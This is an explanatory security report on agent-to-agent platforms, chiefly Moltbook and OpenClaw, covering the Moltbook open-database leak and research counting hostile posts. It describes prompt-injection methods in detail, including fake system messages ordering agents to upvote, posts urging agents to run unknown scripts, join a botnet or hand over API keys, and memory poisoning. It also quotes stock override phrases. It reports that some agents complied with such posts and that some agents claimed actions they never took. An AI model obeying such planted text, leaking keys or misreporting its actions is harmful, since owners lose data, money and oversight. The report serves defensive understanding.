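# Security risks of agent-to-agent platforms: prompt injection, leaked API credentials and the trade in stolen identities

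## What agents hold, where they meet, and how they can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read files, send messages, run commands and pay for things. An agent-to-agent platform is a service where agents belonging to different people post, message one another, exchange add-ons or trade. The best-known is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents that opened in late January 2026. Many of its first members ran on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts.

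This kind of assistant is useful only if it holds its owner's passwords or equivalent secrets. On a platform, it also reads whatever strangers write. Most of the security problems come from this combination, though some are much older and would exist without AI.

### Inside a personal agent

The programmer Peter Steinberger released Clawdbot in late 2025, then renamed it Moltbot and soon afterwards OpenClaw. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that more than 114,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it by 30 January 2026.

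The language model inside an agent only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. When a message arrives from the owner's phone or a timer, the software combines the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its add-ons, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text and sends it to the model. The model produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as "fetch this page" or "run this command". The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces a reply with no further request. A web page that the agent fetches therefore ends up in the same text as its owner's orders. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes this sequence and gives a default time limit of 48 hours for a single run.

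According to an earlier 2026 edition of OpenClaw's security guide, the agent can run arbitrary shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and write files, access the network, and message anyone if the owner has connected WhatsApp. By default, it runs commands on its host machine without asking first. The developers say they chose this deliberately for a single trusted user and don't consider it a vulnerability by itself.

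A model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's memory is a folder of text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the current layout: one file of operating instructions, one for persona and limits, one about the user, one of long-term memories, and a dated log for each day. The software loads the first three files at the start of every session. The agent can rewrite its own memory, and OpenClaw's default instructions let it review and update the long-term file without being asked.

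The keys are stored elsewhere on the same machine. An API key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it use an account on a software service, and a working agent collects many of them. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* places them in a configuration file, a credentials folder and several small databases, all under one hidden directory. The same guide warns that saved transcripts can contain pasted secrets, and that any process or user with access to the files can read them. In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated the storage of tokens and keys in unencrypted files a critical threat. OpenClaw's developers have since moved many of these records into databases and added an option to store a reference in place of the key, which can then be kept in a password manager, for example. But OpenClaw's guide to that option says that owners must turn it on for each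 credential, that plaintext keys still work, and that an agent with file or shell tools can read any plaintext key left within its reach. Auth0, a company that sells login software, found that keys users had deleted survived in backup files.

Keeping the memory folder separate from the credentials folder is therefore good practice, but it does not stop the agent from reading the keys. That requires a sandbox, which restricts the files the agent can open, and OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

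### How an agent joins Moltbook

Joining Moltbook takes an agent's owner about a minute. Willison described the procedure shown on the site's front page in its first days. The owner sends the agent a link to a text file on the site and tells it to follow the instructions there. The agent signs itself up and sends back a claim link, and the owner posts on Twitter to prove ownership.

The text file is a skill, OpenClaw's name for an add-on made of written instructions and often scripts. It directs the agent to save copies of Moltbook's instruction files on the owner's machine and describes how to register, read posts, comment and start new forums. Moltbook generates an API key when the agent registers, and the agent can then use that key to post, as Jeremy Kirk explained for the identity company Okta in *Agents run amok* (2026).

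The skill also makes the agent return to Moltbook regularly. In early 2026 OpenClaw had a "heartbeat", a timer that by default woke the agent every 30 minutes or every hour to work through a list of periodic tasks. Moltbook's skill added an entry telling the agent to fetch a fresh instruction file from Moltbook's site and follow it if four hours had passed since the last visit. Willison pointed out that whoever controls the site, whether its owner or an intruder, can change that file and so give new orders to every agent that fetches it. The agents don't have to read a stranger's post for this to work. OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat file, and according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled checks are now ordinary jobs that the owner can edit or delete. A new installation still starts with one that runs every 30 minutes.

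It is hard to say how many agents return to Moltbook. Its front page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January, and Kirk put the count above 1.6 million five days later, including some simple spam bots. Permiso Security, in *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, thought 10,000 to 15,000 was realistic, because nothing limited how fast one person could register accounts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The 185,000 figure is probably the most useful measure of the platform's scale over the year, although it counts accounts, and one person can run many.

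### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows instructions in outside text that it was only supposed to use as material for its task. For example, an owner asks an agent to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to send the owner's private data to some address, and the agent sends it. On Moltbook, the instruction would be in a post, which another agent may have written. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Gabrielle Tran (2026) sees the risk as built into such networks, since one bot's output is the next bot's input and a single hostile message could in principle spread from agent to agent.

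Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never become a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the fragments of words that a model processes. The owner's request and the stranger's post therefore arrive as one stream. The model has to infer from context and from wording, which the attacker chooses, whether a sentence is an order.

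Software can mark which parts of a model's input are untrusted. OpenClaw wraps outside text in such markers and removes strings that some models would interpret as a change of speaker. This blocks a few attacks, but the markers are just more text in the same input. Training can make a model likely to follow them, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The chance of success has fallen a good deal for strong models. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks over 41 scenarios, where 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two things make these numbers less comforting than they look. The contest counted an attack only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so harm done in plain view did not register. And the same guide cites success rates above 80% against the best defences once human attackers adapt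 to them. A platform also multiplies small rates. If 10,000 agents read one hostile post and 0.5% of them obeyed, the attacker would have 50 agents. (Whether a contest average carries over to a real forum is anyone's guess.)

Weaker models do worse. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent on 34 cases in six risk categories, using the model MiniMax M2.1 and no sandbox. It behaved safely in 57% of the prompt injection and jailbreak cases. This figure is only rough because each category had so few cases, and it combines two problems that Willison wants kept separate. In a jailbreak, users talk a model out of its own rules, which may embarrass the company that made it. In prompt injection, a third party turns the agent against its user. A developer who confuses the two may well decide that neither is their concern.

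OpenClaw's developers do not treat prompt injection as a bug they can fix. They wrote in their earlier guide that it "is not solved", and they usually close reports of successful injections unless the attack also gets past a login check, a policy or a sandbox. This is a defensible way to handle bug reports, but it leaves the owner to decide how much an agent could do if an injection succeeds.

### The lethal trifecta

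Willison's rule of thumb for that decision names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who wants the private data can put instructions in the untrusted content, which reaches the model without any break-in. If the agent follows them, it still needs a way to send the data out before the attacker can get it.

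People underestimate how many tools can give stolen data a way out. An email tool can, but so can any tool that makes a web request, even just to load an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. In one case from 2025, a single GitHub connector supplied all three parts: it could read public comments written by anyone, open the owner's private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Willison observed that when companies fix such flaws in their own products, they usually block the way out. Nobody can do that for a user who combines tools from different makers.

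Any agent on Moltbook has two of the three parts, because it reads untrusted content in the feed and can publish posts to the world. The owner adds the third by connecting an inbox. Willison noticed people buying separate Mac Minis so that OpenClaw could not wreck their main computer, then connecting OpenClaw to their private email anyway. The separate machine protects the files on the main one, but the agent can still reach the email.

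Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* adds a fourth element, persistent memory. An attacker could post harmless-looking fragments that the agent saves to its memory files and acts on days later, when nobody connects the action with the post. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has a reason to find new dangers, but the mechanism follows directly from how the memory files work.

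The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses other harms. An agent can obey a malicious order to delete files or pay someone even if it has no access to private data and no way to send it out.

### Three meanings of "stolen identity"

Reports on agent platforms use the phrase "stolen identity" for losses that have little in common.

An agent's identity can mean its account on a platform. On most platforms, anyone who holds an agent's secret credential can pass as that agent. A thief with a popular agent's Moltbook key could post under its name and, in Kirk's example, promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme. One forum deliberately identifies agents by their keys alone. The writer Howard Rheingold (2026) quoted its front page, which says that there is no login and no account, and that "the key is the citizen". Moltbook can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one, but without an account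 behind the key, it is hard to see how a victim could prove ownership.

An identity can also mean a person's access to a service: a password, an API key, or a session token, which is a string stored after login that keeps a user signed in. A thief who replays a session token needs neither the password nor the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. Permiso Security gives the example of a token for the workplace chat service Slack, which lets an agent write as its owner. Anyone who steals the token from the agent can do the same. Such thefts can harm colleagues and customers and run up the owner's bills. The owner can revoke the token or key, but only after finding out about the theft.

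"Identity" can also mean identity documents, such as a passport scan, a driving licence or a tax number, which a criminal can use to open accounts in the victim's name. These are slow to replace, and a date of birth never changes. An agent may come across such scans in its owner's files or email, but a stolen platform key does not contain them. Claims that somebody is selling "identities", such as those in reports about Molt Road, an alleged black market for agents, are therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind is meant.

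### Four routes out

A secret can leave an agent by four main routes, and they call for different defences.

1. The platform leaks it. Moltbook's open database exposed its agents' keys in January 2026, and no owner could have prevented that. Owners can also cause a leak of this sort themselves: Kirk reports that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found OpenClaw control panels open to the internet behind badly configured servers, with keys, tokens and whole conversation histories inside.

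2. Someone tricks the agent into handing it over, by prompt injection or sometimes just by asking. The agent uses its own tools and its own permissions, so ordinary security software sees a legitimate program doing its job.

3. An add-on or an intermediary takes it. A skill runs with the agent's access, and criminals have planted malicious ones in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue. Intermediaries are easier to overlook. As OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* explains, the agent's files stay on the owner's machine but its messages to the model go out to the provider. Some owners send that traffic through a router, a service that passes requests on to the provider, often at a discount, and whoever runs the router can read everything in them.

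4. Malware copies it. An infostealer is a program that gathers passwords, session tokens and key files from an infected computer; criminals sell or give away the resulting bundle, which they call a log. The agent need not do anything wrong, or even be running. Its folder is simply one more place where keys lie together, often on a machine that its owner never switches off.

One attack can use several of these routes. Permiso Security found a skill in the catalogue whose real purpose was to get the human owner to download a separate malicious program.

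## The open database at Moltbook, January 2026

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Three days later, two researchers separately found that anyone on the internet could read its database and change much of what was in it. They were Jamieson O'Reilly, who had also found the exposed OpenClaw control panels, and Gal Nagli of the cloud security company Wiz. Neither had to trick an agent or guess a password. The flaw was an ordinary one for a website, but Moltbook's readers were programs that might act on what they read.

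Matt Schlicht, the entrepreneur behind Moltbook, built it within days with the help of his own agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a Mac mini, installed OpenClaw, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg and explained his idea for a forum where only agents could post. Programmers call this vibe coding, in which a person describes the software and an AI writes it. Schlicht said publicly that he had not written a line of code. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nagli as saying that Schlicht "didn't do any security at all in the database". Nagli added that Wiz had found the same flaw in many other vibe-coded applications.

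### A public key and a missing rule

Many websites keep their database behind their own server. A visitor's browser requests a page from the server, which looks up the data with a password that only the server has. Moltbook used Supabase, a hosting service that also lets the browser query the database directly. The browser needs a key to do this, so the key has to be in the code that every visitor downloads.

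Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, published on 2 February, reports that the company's researchers found the key within minutes while browsing the site like normal users. This was not in itself a security failure, because Supabase intends the key to be public, and it does little more than identify the project a request is for. Protection is supposed to come from row-level security, a set of database rules that determine who may see or change each row of a table.

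Suppose a forum has two users, Ana and Ben, with one agent each:

| Agent | Owner | Secret token |
|---|---|---|
| Clover | Ana | Ana's secret |
| Rook | Ben | Ben's secret |

The forum's developer turns on row-level security and adds one rule, which lets a user read a row only if the owner column contains that user's name. Ana logs in and uses the public key to request the whole table. The database checks each row against the rule and returns only Clover's. Ben logs in, sends the same request with the same key, and gets only Rook's. A stranger who sends it without logging in gets an empty list, because no row matches. If the developer never turns on row-level security, all three get both rows, including the secrets.

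Wiz used Moltbook's public key to request the names and tokens of a few agents. The database should have returned an empty list or an error, but it returned the tokens of some of the most popular agents on the site. Wiz then requested a table that didn't exist, which produced an error message suggesting the names of real ones, and used a second query interface to find the rest of the database's structure. In all, the database exposed about 4.75 million records.

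O'Reilly had found the same key and the same missing rules, which Wiz credits as an independent discovery. 404 Media broke the story on 31 January. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media's reporters confirmed that the agents' keys were readable and, with O'Reilly's permission, demonstrated the problem. The software company Treblle reports O'Reilly's complaint that two database statements would have fixed the flaw. Two statements may have been enough to protect the agents' keys, the most serious part of the exposure, but the repairs that followed covered at least ten tables.

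### What the database held

The most sensitive table listed about 1.5 million agents. Each record included the agent's secret login token for Moltbook, which was all a thief needed to impersonate it. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly gives the example of an agent belonging to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which an impostor could have used to publish fake opinions on AI safety. The records also held the codes that owners use to claim their agents. A thief could have used a code to claim an agent before its real owner did. This would have lasted longer than impersonation with a stolen token, because the site would then have listed the thief as the owner.

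A separate table listed the Twitter names and email addresses of the owners, a little over 17,000 people. Only the Twitter names were already public. Another table held 29,631 more email addresses, from people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. The database also contained 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents.

Wiz's headline figure of 35,000 email addresses is lower than the combined total for owners and the early-access list, which is more than 46,600. The most likely explanation is that most owners had no email address on file. Owners verify their identity by posting on Twitter, so the site did not need their addresses, and the query Wiz published selects only owners whose email field is not empty. If about 5,400 owners had an address, the total would be 35,000. This is a guess based on the query, as Wiz does not explain the number. SecurityBrief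 Asia gives about 30,000 addresses, which is close to the early-access list alone. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026) gives a figure of over 25,000 accounts, which matches none of the tables Wiz described.

The 1.5 million "API keys" were Moltbook's own tokens, which could only be used to act as an agent on Moltbook. A more consequential confusion is to mistake them for keys to OpenAI, Google or other paid services, which readers could easily do and some coverage encouraged. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* warned that if an agent had been connected during the exposure, "its API keys were public", but only its Moltbook key was. An agent calls its language model from its owner's machine, so Moltbook had no need to hold the model's key, and a thief with the whole agents table could not have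 spent anyone's OpenAI credit.

Keys for outside services leaked through the private messages. Wiz found that agents had shared credentials in some conversations, including OpenAI keys in plain text. It does not say how many, but there were only 4,060 conversations, so this part of the leak was almost certainly far smaller than the headline suggests. It was also worse for the owners affected, because others could use their keys to run up a bill and Moltbook could not cancel them. Why agents share such secrets is a separate problem from the open database.

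### Eighty-eight agents for every owner

Wiz divided the 1.5 million agents by the 17,000 owners, got an average of 88 agents per owner, and concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Many news reports repeated the ratio. The average is correct, but very few owners probably had close to 88 agents.

O'Reilly told Gizmodo that a little over 16,000 accounts had gone through the Twitter check. That is close to the number of owners, so the owners table probably listed only people who had claimed an agent, mostly one each. If so, nearly all the other accounts had no confirmed owner. Someone had registered them, perhaps with a script, and left them there. Nagli was one such person. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that he announced on X that he had created 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Without those accounts, the ratio of accounts to owners falls from 88 to about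 59. Nagli also told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes.

The ratio is therefore good evidence that the membership figure was meaningless, but it does not reliably indicate how many people were behind the accounts, because people who never finished claiming an agent are not counted as owners. Platformer counted about 124,000 posts when the site claimed 1.5 million members, so at most one account in twelve had posted.

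The database could not show whether humans wrote the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to investigate this. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while occasional prompts from a person make the intervals less regular. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the site's first two weeks, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

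This supports Wiz's conclusion better than the ratio does. The evidence is still indirect, because an agent that wakes every four hours and posts only when it finds something interesting would also look irregular.

### Three hours of repairs

Wiz published a timeline of its dealings with Moltbook. All times are UTC, on the night of 31 January to 1 February.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer on X |
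| 22:06 | Wiz reports that outsiders can read the agents table |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Moltbook secures messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still rewrite posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the rewriting |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, among them the early-access list |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures everything that was left |

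The response took three hours and twelve minutes, which is quick for a Saturday night. O'Reilly had also contacted Schlicht, and told Gizmodo that Schlicht said he would have AI try to fix the problem, then stopped replying. It is unclear which of the two reports prompted the fix.

Outsiders could still rewrite posts after two rounds of fixes because those fixes restricted who could read data. Row-level security is set for each table, with separate rules for reading and changing data. Moltbook first closed the tables that outsiders should not read, which did not include the posts table because posts are public. But that table also lacked a rule allowing only a post's author to change it. A developer who checks only whether data is private will miss this kind of problem. Wiz demonstrated it by replacing the title and text of a live post with a notice about its test. After Moltbook blocked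 such changes, Nagli could not restore the post, and the Moltbook team deleted it a few hours later.

An intruder who can edit posts on any forum can embarrass the site or spread lies. Moltbook's readers were agents with tools, so an intruder could also have edited a post to deliver a prompt injection to thousands of them, without using a stolen token. Anyone could already publish hostile text from a new account, but a new post would have had to attract readers. An edited popular post would have kept its author's name, its votes and its place near the top of the page.

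O'Reilly described a subtler version to Gizmodo. Agents read their own earlier posts when they return to the site, so a thief with an agent's token could publish instructions under that agent's name, and the agent might later follow them as its own earlier thinking. The attack is plausible, but O'Reilly did not report trying it on anyone's agent, and nobody has shown it working on Moltbook. Wiz proved that it was possible to edit a post, but did not demonstrate an injection through an edited post.

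### Tokens that someone might already have copied

Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly reported any malicious use of the database before the fix. The only tampering on record was by the researchers and 404 Media's reporters, to show that the database was exposed. Wiz says it has deleted the data it accessed.

Nobody has documented abuse, but that is weak reassurance because nobody was in a good position to notice it. Someone who copied the agents table and posted with a stolen token would have looked exactly like the agent, both to the site and to everyone on it. Li's timing method could not have told a thief from an owner either, since both would post irregularly. The flaw also became public on the same day as the repairs, so some people may have heard of it while parts of the database were still open. Wiz wrote that the exposure raises questions about every post, vote and score on the site from that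 period.

Copied tokens still worked after the database was closed. To disable them, Moltbook had to cancel every token and issue new ones, which O'Reilly doubted it would do. This would lock out all the agents at once, and Moltbook could send replacements only to owners whose contact details it had recorded. That was an obstacle if most owners had no email address on file.

Moltbook seems to have reset its tokens anyway. According to Li, the site went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February with all the tokens reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. TechRadar also reports that Moltbook reset all the keys. But Li's paper isn't quite consistent on this. Li also attributes a burst of evenly timed posts after the restart to agents that "required no manual reconfiguration", which should have been impossible if every old token was invalid. A reset in early February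 is probable, but it may not have covered every token.

### Moltbook since the leak

The repairs closed the open database but did not solve the problem of who was posting. On 5 February, two days after the restart, four accounts posted more than 118,000 comments. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the comments to one operator, though they were varied enough that several could have been involved. All four accounts posted almost nothing afterward.

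Later that month Moltbook added a puzzle meant to keep humans out. It is a sum hidden in garbled text, which a language model can read faster than a person. A human can get past the puzzle by having a language model solve it.

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, but did not disclose the price. The seller was Octane AI, Schlicht's company, which the law firm Goodwin (2026) advised on the deal. Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. In an internal post quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah gave the reason for the purchase as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". At the end of January, however, only about 1% of Moltbook's accounts had a verified owner, and anyone could read the verification codes.

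An observer called Prakash, quoted in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), wrote on 17 March that Meta had cancelled every existing key and that an agent could get a new one only after a human had passed a check and accepted new terms. If that account is right, any token from January that still worked stopped working then, about six weeks after the leak. Digital Today reports that the new terms make owners fully responsible for what their agents do. On a plain reading, that includes anything an agent does by following instructions in a stranger's post.

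The site is still running. By 29 March it reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). On 6 June it had 2,895,874 registered agents, according to its front page, of which 206,839 (about 7%) had a verified human owner. That is a large improvement on January, but the check only ties an account to a person. Using data up to the end of March, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* could not determine whether any given account was an agent acting alone, an agent following its owner's directions, or a human typing.

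## Hostile instructions in Moltbook's posts

Closing the database stopped outsiders from rewriting agents' posts, but it didn't stop people from publishing posts from their own accounts in the hope that other people's agents would follow the instructions in them. Several research groups have counted such posts, with results ranging from about 0.1% of Moltbook's content to more than 10%, but nobody has counted how many agents followed the instructions.

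### From a post to a tool call

On 31 January 2026, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published the same cheerful greeting 1,884 times. The greeting came with text made to look like a system message, which told any AI agent reading it to upvote the post and follow Hackerclaw. The text also included the requests to send to Moltbook to do this. The aim was petty, but an attacker could deliver more dangerous instructions the same way.

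Publishing a post takes one web request that includes the account's Moltbook key. A script can send this request as easily as an agent can, and in January the site had no apparent limit on how often it could be sent.

Moltbook's ranking determines which agents receive a hostile post. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the instruction files that the site was giving to agents some weeks after its launch. The files directed each agent to fetch three lists: the 15 newest posts from its own forums, the 15 newest from the whole site, and the top 10 from the "Hot" ranking. A new post starts on the first two lists and drops off as others arrive. At the time, cryptocurrency spam was filling the main forum so fast that a post stayed visible for ten minutes at best, and sometimes for less than one. The Hot list changed so slowly that some posts had been near the top for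 more than 17 days, and a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes to join them. An attacker can get around these limits by flooding the site, since a thousand copies published in a minute will fill the newest-posts lists for that minute.

Next, a timer on an owner's machine starts the agent's scheduled visit to Moltbook, possibly while the owner is asleep. Visits were at least four hours apart in the launch version and 30 minutes apart in the version Zenity examined. The model requests the newest posts, and the software fetches them and adds them to the model's input. That input now contains the owner's standing instructions, Moltbook's skill and 15 posts by strangers, one of them worded as an order.

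The model usually produces a comment or nothing. If it treats the hostile text in a post as an instruction, it produces a request to use a tool, in this case to send Moltbook an upvote. By default, OpenClaw carries this out with the agent's own key and without asking the owner, so Moltbook receives a valid vote from a valid account. The Moltbook skill already includes instructions for voting and following, so the attacker only has to name the target. ClawHub's security check flagged the skill partly because it recommends saving the key in a plain file and encourages regular automatic use of it.

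An instruction to download and run a script would reach the agent in the same way, and the script would run with the owner's permissions. The skill sensibly warns agents not to send their Moltbook key to other sites, but that warning is part of the same input as the attacker's text.

Zenity tested how well the path works by replacing one post in a saved copy of the feed with its own and having agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models read the copy. The agents largely ignored simple injections, and they skipped or downvoted pushy spam. They responded much better to posts that told a story, ended with an open question, or discussed agents' own settings. Zenity then published many variations of such a post on the real site, each with a harmless link, and used its own accounts to add early upvotes. In less than a week, the link received visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries.

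This is the best evidence that a post on Moltbook can get strangers' agents to act. The number of agents is less certain because people and web crawlers can also read Moltbook. Opening a link is also a minor action, and an agent that opens one may still refuse to run a script it finds there.

### The 10a Labs study

*When Agents Talk*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), provides the most thorough count of hostile posts. It covers 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, collected for the period from 28 January to 13 February. The firm translated non-English posts into English, then used a language model first to separate benign posts from the rest and then to sort the rest into three classes. A post that fitted more than one class was assigned to the most serious.

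| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, flattery, false authority, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, credential theft, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not sorted further | | 513 | 0.22% |

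Experts checked about 400 posts from all four classes and adjusted the model's instructions when they found errors. A security specialist also reviewed the posts that the model had marked as malicious. The last four rows add up to 18.28%, the study's headline figure for harmful posts.

The researchers describe five recurring kinds of attack within the malicious class. The mildest uses fake system messages to collect upvotes and follows. A second offers new abilities to agents that save a file of instructions from the poster's server. One such post would have put the file in the agent's permanent skills folder, where it would keep working long after the post was gone. (Add-ons of this kind are a larger problem in OpenClaw's own catalogue.) Other posts try to obtain API keys, by trickery or by asking outright. Others offer free or cheap access to a language model through the poster's server,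 where the poster could read everything the agent sends.

The fifth kind gets the agent to run commands on its owner's computer. One post invited agents to help build a "Hospital" for agents and gave a single command for joining, which would have downloaded and run an unknown script. Another post was a three-minute guide to becoming a citizen of "MoltGov". Its instructions were to install software that, according to 10a Labs, would have added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and stolen its API keys.

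The study also documents two floods on 31 January, both from Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The first repeated a slogan about trading upvotes and having "no more humans" 5,295 times. It began with one test post at 04:24 UTC and peaked at 16:06, when 4,999 copies appeared within a minute. The second repeated the greeting with the fake system message. It started at 16:33, with 1,018 copies in one minute, and continued in bursts until 20:08. Together the floods made up 3% of all posts in the study, and 10a Labs thinks one operator was probably behind both.

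Posting a flood like this would be harder now. By the time of Zenity's test, Moltbook limited new accounts to one post every two hours and older accounts to one every 30 minutes, and it suspended accounts for repetitive posts. Zenity got around both rules by opening more accounts and using software to vary the text.

### What the 10a Labs percentages measure

The 18.28% figure is a poor measure of the danger to agents. Manipulative posts account for 70% of it, and 10a Labs acknowledges that this class may be too broad. Reviewers disagreed with the model most often on these posts. An agent playing a prophet who demands obedience would fit the definition, and Moltbook had many such characters. Rude or preachy posts also contain no instructions for another agent to carry out. 10a Labs nevertheless concludes from the total that agents are "likely to encounter adversarial instructions as part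 of normal discussion", but only a much smaller number of posts can support that conclusion.

The 1.48% figure is better, but it covers several kinds of post. 10a Labs grouped the malicious posts by similarity into 74 clusters. The largest is a scam about automated trading signals, with 207 posts from two accounts. The second largest has 181 posts predicting the collapse of civilization, also from two accounts, which 10a Labs labels misinformation. Smaller clusters include appeals for fake medical emergencies and disaster relief. These could cost a gullible reader money, particularly an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, but most of them work by persuasion and would look much the same on a forum for people. The cluster labelled prompt injection has 23 posts.

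Yet the malicious class also seems to miss most of the largest injection campaign on record. The greeting flood alone had 1,884 posts. Nearly identical posts should form one big cluster, but no malicious cluster has more than 207 posts, and the 752 malicious posts outside any cluster are far too few to account for the flood. The model probably classified most of the copies as manipulative, since they only asked for votes. If the 1.48% includes none of them, adding them would raise it to 2.3%.

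Very few agents may have read the average malicious post. All 74 clusters average fewer than five upvotes, so these posts had little chance of reaching the Hot list. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. It reports that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones, 309 against 51 on average, and concludes that the platform rewards attacks. But the attack average depends heavily on four posts with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, mostly calls for agents to awaken and free themselves. Even if all 15,915 attacks counted in the paper were posts, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The scores are also doubtful because another post in the same data described a bug in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it.

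10a Labs did not try to measure how many agents the hostile posts compromised. Zhang and colleagues came closest by analyzing replies to attack posts. They classed 4.9% of the replies as compliant, 7.5% as warnings or other defensive replies, and 17% as discussing the post as an interesting idea. However, a compliant reply is weak evidence that an agent was hijacked, because an agent can say it has done something without doing it. An agent that did run a command might also not reply at all.

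### Where the 2.6% comes from

The most quoted figure about hostile content on Moltbook is that 2.6% of all posts contain prompt injections. It comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), which Riegler and Gautam, two researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, finished on 31 January. They collected 19,802 posts from the site's first three days, a little under half of those published, and counted 506 with instructions aimed at agents. Sixty of the posts were by thehackerman, and 59 of these were duplicates.

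The report's appendix explains in detail how the researchers measured sentiment and grouped topics, but not how they identified injections. Their formula for scoring spam includes a check for "API injection patterns", so they may have searched for typical strings of text. Without knowing the method, readers can't tell how many of the 506 were real attempts and how many were something else, such as warnings that quoted one. Riegler and Gautam counted attempts, not results, so their data can't show that such manipulation was effective, although they call it "both effective and scalable" in Simula's published abstract.

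The finding became more alarming as others repeated it. Tran accurately reported the count of 506 and described the example injection as a request for upvotes and follows. Cardiet (2026), in *Moltbook and the Illusion of "Harmless" AI-Agent Communities*, a post for the security company Vectra AI, attributed the 2.6% only to "researchers" and added that the instructions were invisible to humans and directed agents to reveal API keys. Riegler and Gautam do call the instructions hidden, but their account of the 506 posts does not mention API keys, and the one example they print is a request for upvotes and follows. Human or Not's *Why the "AI Agents Interacting" Story Around Moltbook Is Misleading* then credited the finding to Vectra AI.

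Other researchers have used different methods and arrived at very different numbers. They include Keane (2026), a master's student who wrote *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and Manik and Wang (2026), who wrote *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*.

| Study | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Rule not given | 2.6% prompt injection |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Language model, then expert review | 1.48% malicious, of any kind |
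| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Text patterns | 3.3% attacks, 0.12% prompt injection |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Keywords | 10.07% prompt injection |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Score for commands and imperative wording | 18.4% "action-inducing" |

The estimates differ mostly because the studies define prompt injection differently. Zhang and colleagues used a later version of Simula's data, but they classed posts containing commands for Moltbook's servers separately, as "API injection". That class and prompt injection together make up about 2.1% of the material, which is close to Simula's figure. Zhang and colleagues' lead example of a prompt injection is the post about the voting bug, which is really a bug report with dangerous code attached. Manik and Wang's measure is broader still and would include an honest guide to installing a program.

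Most of Keane's keyword matches were for phrases such as "you are now" and "pretend you are", which also occur in harmless role-play. On Keane's own counts, the match rate rose slightly, from 8.8% in an earlier sample (4,209 matches in 47,735 items) to 10.07%. Keane gives the earlier rate as 18.85% and attributes the apparent fall to one very active account.

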